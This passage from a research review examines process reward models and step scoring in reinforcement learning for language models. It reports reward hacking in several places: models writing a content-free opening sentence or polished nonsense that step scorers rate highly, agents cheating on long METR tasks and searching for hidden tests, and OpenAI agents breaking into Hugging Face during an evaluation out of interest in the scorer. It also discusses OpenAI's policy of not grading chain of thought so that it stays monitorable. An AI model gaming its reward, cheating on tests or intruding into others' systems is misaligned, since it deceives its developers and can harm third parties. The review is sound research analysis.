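| None | 55.9 | 56.7 | 17.2 | 19.1 |
| Whole proof only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
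| Both, tactic scores summed | 55.3 | 57.5 | 18.1 | 18.6 |
| Both, each tactic its own score | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |

Giving each tactic only its own score did better in all four columns than summing the scores. With a sum, the first tactic in a ten-tactic proof that goes wrong at the sixth would get $5 \times (-0.05) + 5 \times (-0.1) = -0.75$, fifteen times its own score, for errors it may not have contributed to. In a valid proof, the first of ten tactics would earn twice as much as the first of five. Kim and Yun found training with sums unstable, but the instability was much milder than the collapses on maths problems in ordinary language. In their version, the average proof length stayed steady.

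Tactic scores gave modest gains over rewarding only the whole proof. They added about 1.3 points on MiniF2F and either 1.2 points or nothing on ProofNet, but most of the figures vary by up to a point between measurements. A second prover improved by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Kim and Yun did not compare Lean with a learned PRM, because no large set of step labels exists for Lean proofs.

Kim and Yun also relate their scores to potential-based shaping. For any one proof attempt, they set the final potential to zero and work backwards, choosing each earlier potential so that the differences between successive potentials match the tactic scores. This is possible for any list of rewards, including the corridor bonus that makes a robot shuttle back and forth. The shaping theorem requires a single potential for each unfinished proof, whatever comes next, but here the same opening gets different scores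 depending on whether the proof later succeeds. They therefore claim no guarantee and offer the comparison only as a way to understand the design.

Lean can check that a tactic is valid, but not that it is useful. In an attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers into an equation about an unknown function, then called a tactic for linear arithmetic that couldn't handle such functions, and the proof failed. Lean marked the error at that last call, so the nine substitutions, which had brought the proof no closer to completion, got the same milder score of −0.05 that useful tactics would have got in a failed proof.

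## What step scorers respond to when a model is trained against them

When training adds up step scores, a model gains reward by writing filler steps. Clip, Delta and the lowest-score rule remove most of that gain, but they still depend on the PRM's scores, which may measure the wrong thing. A step can score 0.95 because its reasoning is sound or merely because it resembles sound steps in the PRM's training data. In solutions not optimised against the PRM, soundness and this resemblance usually occur together.

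In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when step scores and correctness diverge, using two families of open process reward models (PRMs). Skywork's PRMs estimate after each step how likely the solution is to end in the right answer, so they used the last step's score as the reward. Qwen's PRM is designed to identify the first wrong step, so they used the lowest step score. Neither reward can exceed 1, however many steps the model writes.

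### Changing the text that a PRM scores

Before training anything, Tiwari and colleagues tested the PRMs on altered solutions from ProcessBench. They used GPT-4o either to reword a solution without changing its reasoning or to introduce a fault. The table gives the average change in score for the 7-billion-parameter PRM from each family.

| Change | Skywork | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.02 | −0.01 |
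| Numbers in the question changed | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.15 | −0.78 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Question deleted | −0.20 | −0.07 |

Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that current PRMs detect fluent writing instead of verifying reasoning is too strong for these results. Both PRMs scored a solution much lower when the numbers in the question no longer matched it, even though the solution read just as fluently.

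The PRMs differed most when a step contained an unfounded assumption. One example adds the words "assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a remainder calculation and leaves the rest unchanged. The difference fits what each PRM learned to predict. Qwen's PRM should mark the assumption down as an error, but the assumption hardly affects the chance of a right answer if the rest of the calculation ignores it.

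It is less clear which PRM handles an unrelated question better. *Reward Under Attack* reports that Skywork's scores typically fall by about 0.8 while Qwen's stay high, but in the paper's own averages Qwen's scores fell further.

Deleting the question barely changed Qwen's score. A process reward model (PRM) that checks only for errors has no reason to penalize a correct calculation, even when nobody can tell what the calculation is for.

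### Training on the scores alone

Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME competition, with the score from a process reward model (PRM) as the only reward. With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 or 4 per cent, or about one of the year's 30 problems. The model had learned to write elaborate but faulty mathematics.

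When a model was trained against Qwen's process reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." and then stopped.

The lowest-score rule did not prevent this collapse because each added step is another chance to fail. If each step of a genuine attempt has a 95 per cent chance of passing, ten steps have only about a 60 per cent chance of all passing, whereas a single sentence that makes no mathematical claim always passes. Under a similar rule, Cheng and colleagues' model ended up writing "Thank you".

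Searching directly for token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions worked well against the small Skywork PRM but not against the Qwen PRM, even though the trained model exploited the Qwen PRM more completely.

### How much of the gain was style?

To find out what the model had learned from Skywork's PRM, Tiwari and colleagues took its solutions to problems from the following year's AIME and had them reworded. If the higher scores came from better mathematics, rewording should not have affected them. The model's solutions had scored 0.246 on average before training and scored 0.641 after it. Rewording lowered the trained model's average to 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

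$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%.$$

Rewording removed 43 per cent of the gain, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. The other 57 per cent remained, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. Accuracy stayed near zero during training, so much of the remaining gain probably came from content that looked mathematical but was wrong.

The test also does not identify which features of style mattered. Training had selected the wording for its high score, so almost any change to it might have lowered the score. The 43 per cent measures how much of the gain depended on the model's own wording, for one PRM on one set of problems.

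The drop of 0.169 is much larger than the 0.02 drop when ordinary solutions were reworded. The two tests used Skywork PRMs of different sizes, which may account for some of the difference. But Pan and colleagues give a reason to expect such a result. Even slightly reworded text is probably new to the PRM, and the PRM's scores are less reliable far from its training data. A developer who checked only that rewording barely changed the scores of ordinary solutions would have had no warning of the larger drop.

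The training runs were a severe test because a model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve almost none of these problems, so it had little chance of raising its score through better reasoning. With no reward for right answers, nothing else in training favoured them. On easier problems, where a model can raise its score by improving its mathematics as well as by making it look better, accuracy often rises for some time before any collapse, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' runs. *Reward Under Attack* shows what these PRMs reward when correct solutions are nearly absent, which is also when developers would most like a dense reward to help.

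### Are noisy labels to blame?

Process reward models (PRMs) may be prone to reward hacking because they learn from unreliable labels. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, finds that PRMs are often better than outcome-based scorers at choosing among finished solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. The survey links this difference to reward hacking, which it attributes to noisy step scores and perhaps to a shortage of step labels.

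Step labels inferred from final answers are known to be noisy, because a model can recover from a bad step or fail after a good one. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) write in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that such labels can only complement judgements of whether a step is correct, citing Zhang, Zheng and colleagues' 2025 study of how to develop PRMs.

But the amount of noise may matter less than which responses are scored wrongly. Suppose a PRM scores 99 kinds of response correctly and gives full marks to one worthless kind. If all kinds are equally common, the PRM is 99 per cent accurate, yet a model trained on its scores can learn to write only the worthless kind. If the same number of errors were scattered at random, the model could not gain much by changing how it writes.

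Gadetsky and colleagues' own experiments support this. They trained a PRM, called uPRM, without human labels or known answers. Their method assumes that a solution's first error is at a particular step, then marks that step incorrect and the earlier steps correct. An ordinary language model gives the probability of each mark, and high probabilities mean the assumed position is plausible. The method scores several solutions together, which gives better judgements than scoring each alone. It then trains the PRM to favour the plausible positions.

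By the usual standard, the resulting PRM, uPRM, is mediocre at judging solutions. On the solutions it was trained on, it located the first error in only 33 per cent of the flawed ones and recognised 65 per cent of the correct ones. Gadetsky and colleagues also trained a second PRM with the same architecture on the same solutions, using human labels. The two were about equally good at choosing the best of eight answers. Averaged over three benchmarks, the chosen answers were right 60.1 per cent of the time with uPRM and 60.0 per cent with the other.

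### A process reward that lasted

The two PRMs performed very differently as rewards. Gadetsky and colleagues trained three language models on maths problems with each PRM, using Cheng and colleagues' lowest-score method, and repeated each run three times. A full run was 532 updates, about twice as long as Cheng and colleagues' run lasted before failing. The table shows average accuracy in per cent on three benchmarks. For runs that collapsed, it shows the accuracy of the last model version saved before the collapse, if there was one.

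| Model | Known answers only | PRM with human labels | uPRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8, collapsed after several hundred updates | 47.3, no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | collapsed within 50 updates | 54.3, no collapse |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | collapsed at about update 30 | 48.6, collapsed at about update 100 |

Both Qwen2.5-Math models completed training on uPRM's scores alone with no sign of reward hacking, and they outperformed the same models trained on known answers. This is direct evidence against Cheng and colleagues' view that collapse is inevitable when such a PRM supplies the only reward. It also weakens the inference from *Reward Under Attack* that a PRM's blind spots will necessarily dominate training. However, the models were already good at mathematics and could earn more reward by solving more problems.

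The third model did collapse, so a PRM that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. Its failure was milder than those under the PRM with human labels, where models wrote almost nothing, sometimes just blank lines. Under uPRM, the model wrote one correct opening step and stopped. When asked for the value of $c$ in a parabola through two given points, it said that it would start by using the two points, and this response scored 0.98.

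To find out whether the labels or the training method caused the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third PRM with the ordinary method, but on uPRM's labels instead of human ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on this PRM's scores, it no longer wrote empty replies, but it put a whole solution into a single long step. The type of failure therefore seems to depend mainly on the labels. Gadetsky and colleagues count this too as hacking, but the example they print is a complete solution with the right answer, so the behaviour may have reduced accuracy only slightly.

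They do not know why the human labels did worse. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because Cheng and colleagues' PRM also learned from human labels for the same dataset, and training against it lasted much longer. The PRM with noisier labels gave the safer reward. Similarly, the average accuracy of the labels for Müller and Kudenko's robot arm did not predict where they did harm.

Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems did not reliably help. With the human-labelled PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed earlier when training included them. A similar mixture made training more stable in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, so the benefit may depend on the PRM and on how much weight the known answers get.

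### Reducing the weight of the step scores

Another approach is to assume that a model will eventually exploit the step scores, and to stop using them before that happens. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) applies this to a video-editing agent. When the step reward kept a fixed weight, it continued to rise after update 30 while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence, which the step reward encouraged, and often used up its action budget before committing to a final edit.

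The researchers then reduced the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30. On the Fine Cut tasks, this raised the agent's score by 0.141 over the untrained agent, compared with 0.050 for training on outcomes alone. The result agrees with the proof in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that early guidance can reduce the experience an agent needs if its influence then fades. But the researchers chose the schedule after seeing when the fixed weight began to do harm, which they could see only because they had an outcome reward to compare with.

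Other methods keep the step scores throughout training but limit how they are used. Liu, Xu and colleagues' survey describes Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code that adds a reward for the reasoning only if the program works. PROF uses step scores to select training examples, keeping right answers whose steps score well and wrong answers whose steps score badly.

A rule like Posterior-GRPO's would have given the empty opening sentence no reward, because that sentence never leads to a right answer. Such a rule can still favour a less accurate style of solution. In the Delta example, one opening scores 0.95 and succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the other scores 0.3 and succeeds 70 per cent of the time. If a right answer earns 1 plus the step score and a wrong answer earns nothing, they earn $0.6 \times 1.95 = 1.17$ and $0.7 \times 1.3 = 0.91$ on average, so training again favours the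 less accurate one. A smaller weight on the step score would fix this example, since at a weight of 0.1 the averages are about 0.66 and 0.72.

The rule also removes much of the reason for using a dense reward. If every attempt at a hard problem fails, they all earn zero and the step scores have no effect.

### Step rewards that teach nothing

A process reward can also fail without being exploited. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on two kinds of puzzle. Half of the puzzles had no answer. In one kind, the model reads statements comparing the prices of dishes and must work out one dish's price, or reply "Unknown" if a necessary statement is missing. When trained with outcome rewards, all three models learned to reply "Unknown" every time, which is correct for half of the puzzles.

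None of the process rewards that Liu, Dhole and colleagues tried gave the models a useful signal on either kind of puzzle, even though the task looks ideal for such rewards because a program can check every intermediate price. They divided the reasoning by sentence, by line and by explicit markers. They scored the steps with a language model, with rules that matched intermediate values, and with measures of the model's own uncertainty. They also varied how they combined the step and outcome rewards. Where a plausible step reward existed, it suited only one of the two kinds of puzzle.

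The paper gives no figures for this, so we can't tell how close any design came to working. This is a failure to learn rather than reward hacking, and it had a different remedy. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of attempts raised accuracy on the price puzzles from 50.0 per cent to 60.6 for the smallest model, 99.3 for the middle-sized one and 65.7 for the largest. A worked solution gives the model a correct example to learn from. Step scores can only rank what the model already does, so even accurate scores may not help if none of its attempts contains much worth reinforcing.

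### Scorers that explain their judgements

A PRM of the kind described so far gives only a number. A *generative* scorer writes an assessment and then derives the score from it, so someone can check whether the reasons support the score. But training the scorer to write assessments requires another reward, which the scorer can also exploit.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a scorer rewarded for writing critiques similar to those people had written. At first the reward measured how many of the human points its critiques covered, and the scorer learned to write far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises extra points. After longer training, the scorer repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the model that compared the critiques to check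 for repetition first.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, built a second check into training. DeepSeek's system writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. A *verifier* lists the faults in each proof and grades the whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. The grade depends on the reasoning and not just the final answer, but it isn't a process reward in the strict sense because each proof gets only one grade.

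Shao and colleagues first rewarded the verifier for matching the grades of human experts. But the verifier could earn full reward for a flawed proof by giving the right grade and citing faults that don't exist. To prevent this, they trained a *meta-verifier* to judge whether the cited faults exist and justify the grade. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so that a right grade based on invented faults earns nothing.

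The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's assessments rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's grades. But the meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so some of the rise may reflect assessments that score higher without being better.

The proof-writing model also has to grade its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the verifier's grade plus 0.24 times a score for its self-assessment. If the written analysis in the self-assessment gets full marks, a worthless proof earns 0.24 when the model rates it worthless and nothing when the model rates it perfect, while a sound proof rated correctly earns 1. A reply with no proof can't earn much, because the verifier's instructions count missing steps as faults. Qwen's PRM had no such rule and gave full marks to a sentence that proved nothing.

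Shao and colleagues also kept updating the verifier. As the proof writer improved, its new proofs contained faults that the verifier could miss in a single pass, so the researchers ran the verifier on each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check the reported faults.

Repeated readings find more faults but also raise more false alarms, which the meta-verifier is meant to reject. If one reading has a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault, 64 independent readings will almost certainly find it. But if each reading also has a 2 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, a sound proof has only about a 27 per cent chance of passing all 64. In the last two rounds of training, labels produced this way entirely replaced human ones, and Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

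However, repeated readings by the same verifier are not fully independent. If the verifier consistently misses some kind of fault, reading a proof 64 times will not catch it, and training could make proofs with that fault more common.

Human experts graded the system's best proofs from recent competitions, which gives an outside check on the verifier. By their grades, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The search for proofs used at least 64 candidates per problem and up to 16 rounds of revision. The results are good evidence that the verifier's judgements remained useful after a model had trained against them, but they don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed compared with the search and the repeated retraining.

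## What developers report from large training runs

Before building this verifier, DeepSeek tried PRMs for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and gave them up, for reasons explained in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). Few outsiders could check this account by repeating the work. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, from a base model with 671 billion parameters for 10,400 updates, using 512 solutions per update, or about 5.3 million in all. If some kinds of hacking appear only in large models or late in training, developers will see them first.

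### Why DeepSeek gave up PRMs

R1-Zero's reward came entirely from rules and gave equal weight to correct answers and to putting the reasoning between the required markers. A rule checked the final answer to maths problems, and the model's programs had to pass a set of tests. With this reward, accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

The starting accuracy helps to explain why DeepSeek could do without step scores. It sampled 16 solutions to each question, and if each has a 15.6 per cent chance of being right, there is about a 93 per cent chance that at least one is, so training usually has a correct solution to reinforce. DeepSeek had also tried smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, but these made no meaningful progress on AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A dense reward might have been more useful for these smaller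 models. In its account of PRMs, DeepSeek doesn't say which models it tried them on.

One of DeepSeek's objections is that small steps are hard to define in general reasoning. A line of a calculation is an obvious step, and a tactic in a Lean proof is an even clearer one, but an argument about how to design a program may not divide into steps this way. Smaller experiments support this objection, since models trained by Cheng and colleagues and by Gadetsky and colleagues learned to write whole solutions as a single step.

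Judging whether a step is correct is also hard. DeepSeek says that automatic labels may be unsatisfactory and that human labelling is hard to scale up. Steps were probably even harder to judge in R1-Zero's solutions, because the model learned to check its work, go back and try other approaches. In the supplement to the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek adds that predicting the final reward from an unfinished solution is less feasible when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

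If the model writes a wrong line, then corrects it and reaches the right answer, Cheng and colleagues' lowest-score rule still gives the solution the wrong line's score, the same score it would get without the correction. An outcome reward gives full marks to the corrected solution and none to the uncorrected one, which suits a developer who wants the model to learn to check its work.

DeepSeek's remaining objection is that a PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that retraining it takes more compute and complicates the whole process. "Inevitably" is stronger than the published evidence supports. DeepSeek cites a 2022 paper on reward models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton for the claim, and elsewhere says only that trained reward models are susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. Two of Gadetsky and colleagues' models finished training on step scores without any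 sign of reward hacking, although R1-Zero trained for about twenty times as many updates.

DeepSeek concluded mainly that the advantages of PRMs in large-scale training were limited compared with the extra computing they needed. Like Cheng and colleagues, it found PRMs good at ranking finished answers. It added that its failure with PRMs doesn't mean they can't produce effective reasoning models.

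DeepSeek also abandoned tree search, another method that depends on judging unfinished answers. A program explores many continuations of a partial answer, and a second model, the *value model*, estimates which are promising. DeepSeek found it difficult to train a value model accurate enough to keep improving the language model from one round to the next.

The journal version repeats the objections to PRMs and the caveat almost word for word. Its supplement has no table or figure on PRMs, so readers can't tell how much accuracy they added, how much compute they used or what the hacked solutions looked like.

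### Rewards on reasoning that DeepSeek kept

R1-Zero's output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, and the model had learned little about tasks such as writing. DeepSeek therefore added further rewards when training the final model, R1, including some for the reasoning text.

| Reward | Text it depends on | How DeepSeek computed it | When DeepSeek used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answer or program | Rule | R1-Zero and R1 |
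| Format | Markers around the reasoning | Rule | R1-Zero and R1 |
| Language | Reasoning | Share of words in the target language | R1 |
| Helpfulness | Final summary | Trained model | Last 400 updates of R1 |
| Safety | Reasoning and summary | Trained model | Last 400 updates of R1 |

None of these rewards scores individual steps, so none is strictly a process reward. DeepSeek added the language reward directly to the final reward and found that it slightly reduced the model's performance, which shows that a developer may accept slightly worse performance in return for more readable reasoning. The language reward is also hard to exploit with filler because it cannot exceed 1. If 80 of 100 words are in English, adding 100 more English words raises an English-language reward only from 0.8 to 0.9.

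DeepSeek used the trained scorers only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training on preference rewards may lead to reward hacking. These scorers judge whole responses, so the risk came from using a trained scorer, not from rewarding every step. DeepSeek also rejected both trained outcome scorers and PRMs for reasoning tasks. Its experience is therefore better evidence against learned rewards in long training runs than against dense rewards.

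DeepSeek later went back to a trained scorer for the proof-writing model that Shao and colleagues describe. In doing so, it accepted the repeated retraining that it had listed in the R1 paper as a drawback of process reward models (PRMs).

Some dense rewards do not assess reasoning. PPO, a common training method, reduces the reward at every token by a penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model. Because the model maximises the total reward, the penalty may also discourage long answers, according to the supplement. If the penalty averages 0.0001 per token, a solution of 10,000 tokens loses 1 point, which could cancel the whole reward for a right answer. DeepSeek's own method, GRPO, adds the penalty directly to the training objective instead of including it in the reward. DeepSeek compared the two methods on maths problems, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the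 penalty, and PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning of another setting.

### Why OpenAI wants graders not to see the reasoning

OpenAI has a different objection to scoring reasoning. On 29 September 2026 it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before its answer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* lists "Prevent training on chain-of-thought" among the guidelines.

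OpenAI wants to keep models' chains of thought useful for monitoring. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat, which makes the cheating easier to detect. When training rewards written reasoning, a model can learn to write whatever scores well, and its chain of thought may then reveal less about how it reaches its answers.

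The policy is older than the guidelines. *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes an earlier statement that OpenAI could not train policy compliance or user preferences into the chain of thought if it wanted to monitor that reasoning for signs of manipulation. It also quotes a December 2024 paper in which OpenAI's researchers say they avoided direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, to reduce the chance of encouraging deceptive reasoning.

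A developer who follows this policy can't use a process reward on the chain of thought, even an accurate one. The developer could still score steps that appear elsewhere, such as an agent's actions or the lines of a submitted proof. DeepSeek, by contrast, scored both R1's reasoning and its final summary for safety. It scored only the summary for helpfulness, to interfere less with the reasoning.

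OpenAI's stated reason for its policy concerns monitoring, so the policy isn't evidence that process rewards make models less accurate. The policy can also be hard to follow. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor the models, and Redwood mostly agreed with its analysis. This gives some reassurance about accidental grading, but a PRM would deliberately score every step of the reasoning, so the effect could be much larger.

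### Hacking without dense rewards

An outcome reward can still be misspecified after dense rewards are removed. Suppose a programming task is to write a function that adds two numbers, and the tests check that 2 and 3 give 5 and that 4 and 4 give 8. A program that returns those two answers for those inputs, and 0 for everything else, passes both tests and earns the same reward as a correct program. More tests would narrow the gap between the reward and what the developer wants, but they can't cover every pair of numbers.

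Capable agents do exploit such gaps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating and that some agents searched for hidden test cases, according to URIBurner's summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Anthropic has also studied reward hacking in environments from its own production training. In its September guidelines, OpenAI warns developers not to reinforce reward hacks, and recommends reviewing the training data and adjusting graders to penalise models that try to exploit a test environment.

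The 16 per cent figure is the share of successful runs that involved cheating, so the share of all runs could be lower or higher. If an agent cheats in 8 of 100 runs, and all 8 count as successes along with 42 honest runs, then 16 per cent of the successful runs involve cheating but only 8 per cent of all runs do. If the agent also cheated in many of the failed runs, the overall share could be higher than 16 per cent. The figure also comes from hard evaluation tasks, which may offer more reasons or opportunities to cheat than ordinary work.

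In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that their main motive seemed to be interest in how the evaluation's scorer worked. Because this happened in an evaluation, it isn't direct evidence that the agents had hacked a reward in training. But it shows that agents may put a great deal of effort into how a task is scored instead of the task itself, and a developer can't prevent that just by leaving out rewards for intermediate steps.

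### Tracing a hack to a reward

Developers' reports cover only the reward hacking that somebody noticed and decided to publish, so they can't show how often it occurs. An outside investigation depends less on what the developer chooses to publish, but it also has limits. Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, and OpenAI could redact their report. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. The transcripts they examined were not fully reliable either, since 7 per cent were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

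Finding a model's motive is also different from finding the reward that produced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants these investigations to answer, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

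An agent's behaviour alone may not reveal its cause. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. In training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Someone who saw it run past a coin in a new level might blame the reward, although the reward was for exactly what the designer wanted. Similarly, agents might study a scorer because training rewarded them for cheating, or because they learned a more general habit of investigating whatever affects their results. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, are developing a way to measure whether a model seeks reward, which could help to separate these explanations.

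Even if investigators identified the reward responsible, they would not know what would have happened with a dense reward. A step reward might have discouraged the agents from working on the scorer if it scored those steps as irrelevant to the task, but it might also have given them another scorer to exploit. DeepSeek had the chance to compare hacking with and without step scores when it tried PRMs for R1, but it did not publish such a comparison.

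## Treating a process reward as evidence of what its designer wants

A developer who wants to use step scores despite these risks could treat them as evidence of what the designer wants in the situations she had in mind, which is how inverse reward design (IRD) treats a written reward. The table compares a process reward model (PRM) with Alice's robot, which encountered lava after training on dirt and grass.

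| Part of IRD | Alice's robot | A PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Points for each kind of terrain | The step score |
| Training world | Maps of dirt and grass | The labelled problems and the models that wrote the labelled solutions |
| True reward | Arrive quickly, avoid grass and lava | Sound reasoning that solves the problem |
| New world | Maps with lava | Whatever text the policy writes as training changes it |

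The first two columns come from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The third extends their idea, since their paper deals with robots and does not discuss language models. A brief search of preprints found no direct application of IRD to a language model, though one may exist.

The correspondence is weakest for the training world. In IRD, the designer chooses a reward because of the behaviour it leads to. The developer of a PRM usually trains it to reproduce labels, then checks how well it ranks finished answers or locates errors, all before any policy has trained on its scores. The developer's choice is therefore good evidence that the scores can rank solutions from existing models, but hardly any evidence about how a policy trained on them would behave.

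A policy trained on a PRM is also more likely to run into errors in its reward than the robot was. Lava was placed at random on the robot's test maps, but a policy in training moves towards any text that scores well, so it tends to find the text that the PRM overrates.

### Two readings of the same labels

Suppose a developer wants a PRM to reward valid steps, and in every labelled solution the valid steps are also the only ones that read as valid. The labels then fit the rules "the step is valid" and "the step reads as valid" equally well, so the PRM may have learned either rule or a mixture.

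A label on a step where the two rules agree is equally probable under both, so even a million more such labels wouldn't change the odds. But if people follow their rule correctly 95 per cent of the time, a label that marks a piece of polished nonsense as wrong is $0.95/0.05 = 19$ times as probable under the first rule as under the second. Two such labels, with independent errors, are 361 times as probable.

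Training leads the policy to produce text that the rules score differently. The next table gives invented scores for three responses to a hard problem, and the average treats the rules as equally likely.

| Response | "Is valid" | "Reads like valid" | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine attempt | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| Polished nonsense | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One opening sentence, then nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

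A policy that maximises the average score will produce the nonsense rather than the genuine attempt. Worst-case scoring reverses this, as it did for the path across the lava. But the opening sentence gets full marks under both rules, because it contains no error and reads well. Tiwari and colleagues' model learned to give this response when trained against Qwen's PRM. To reject it, the developer would have to consider a third rule, such as "the step brings the solution closer", which would score it 0. Worst-case scoring works only if one of the candidate rules penalises the hack, just as the robot avoided lava only if its prior included a large enough penalty.

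Under IRD, an agent can respond to this kind of doubt by planning for the worst case, staying near familiar behaviour, or asking the designer. Researchers have tested rough equivalents of the first two on language models, mostly with scorers that rate whole responses instead of individual steps.

### Scoring with several reward models

A developer can't list every rule that fits the labels, but can train several reward models on the same data and see where they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained groups of five that differed only in their random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement,

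$$R(q,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i(q,a) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_i\big[R_i(q,a)\big],$$

where $R_i(q,a)$ is model $i$'s score for answer $a$ to prompt $q$, $k$ is the number of models and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty.

A much larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, stood in for human judgement. It labelled the training data and scored the final results. In one version of the experiment, the researchers made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between people.

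When the ensembles chose the best of up to 12,500 answers, the larger model scored their choices about 30 per cent higher than a single reward model's choices, and about 75 per cent higher when the labels were noisy. As the number of answers grew, quality never fell with the lowest score or the disagreement penalty, but it did fall with the plain average when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. The two cautious rules reduced the damage but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the ensembles lost almost no performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the resulting answers were much worse.

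These results depend on the members making different mistakes. If each of five models has an independent 30 per cent chance of overrating a response, all five overrate it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If the mistake comes from something they share, all five could overrate it 30 per cent of the time.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how much ensemble members have in common. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often and tended to overrate each other's highest-scoring answers.

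More varied ensembles did better. On a summarising task, a larger reward model compared the selected answers with the original policy's. It preferred the selected answers 85.3 per cent of the time when a single reward model selected them, 87.3 per cent when five models with the same pretraining did, and 90 per cent when the five had different pretraining. The larger reward model was trained on the same data, so these figures may be too favourable.

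Even the most varied ensembles shared some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. Summary length and copying from the source text both doubled. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the model had less to get wrong because it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

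Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. An IRD posterior stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations, at least in a small grid. If the training world had no lava, the posterior keeps every lava weight that the prior allowed. An ensemble contains only the few rules that similar networks happen to learn, and those rules might all reward a step for reading like a valid one.

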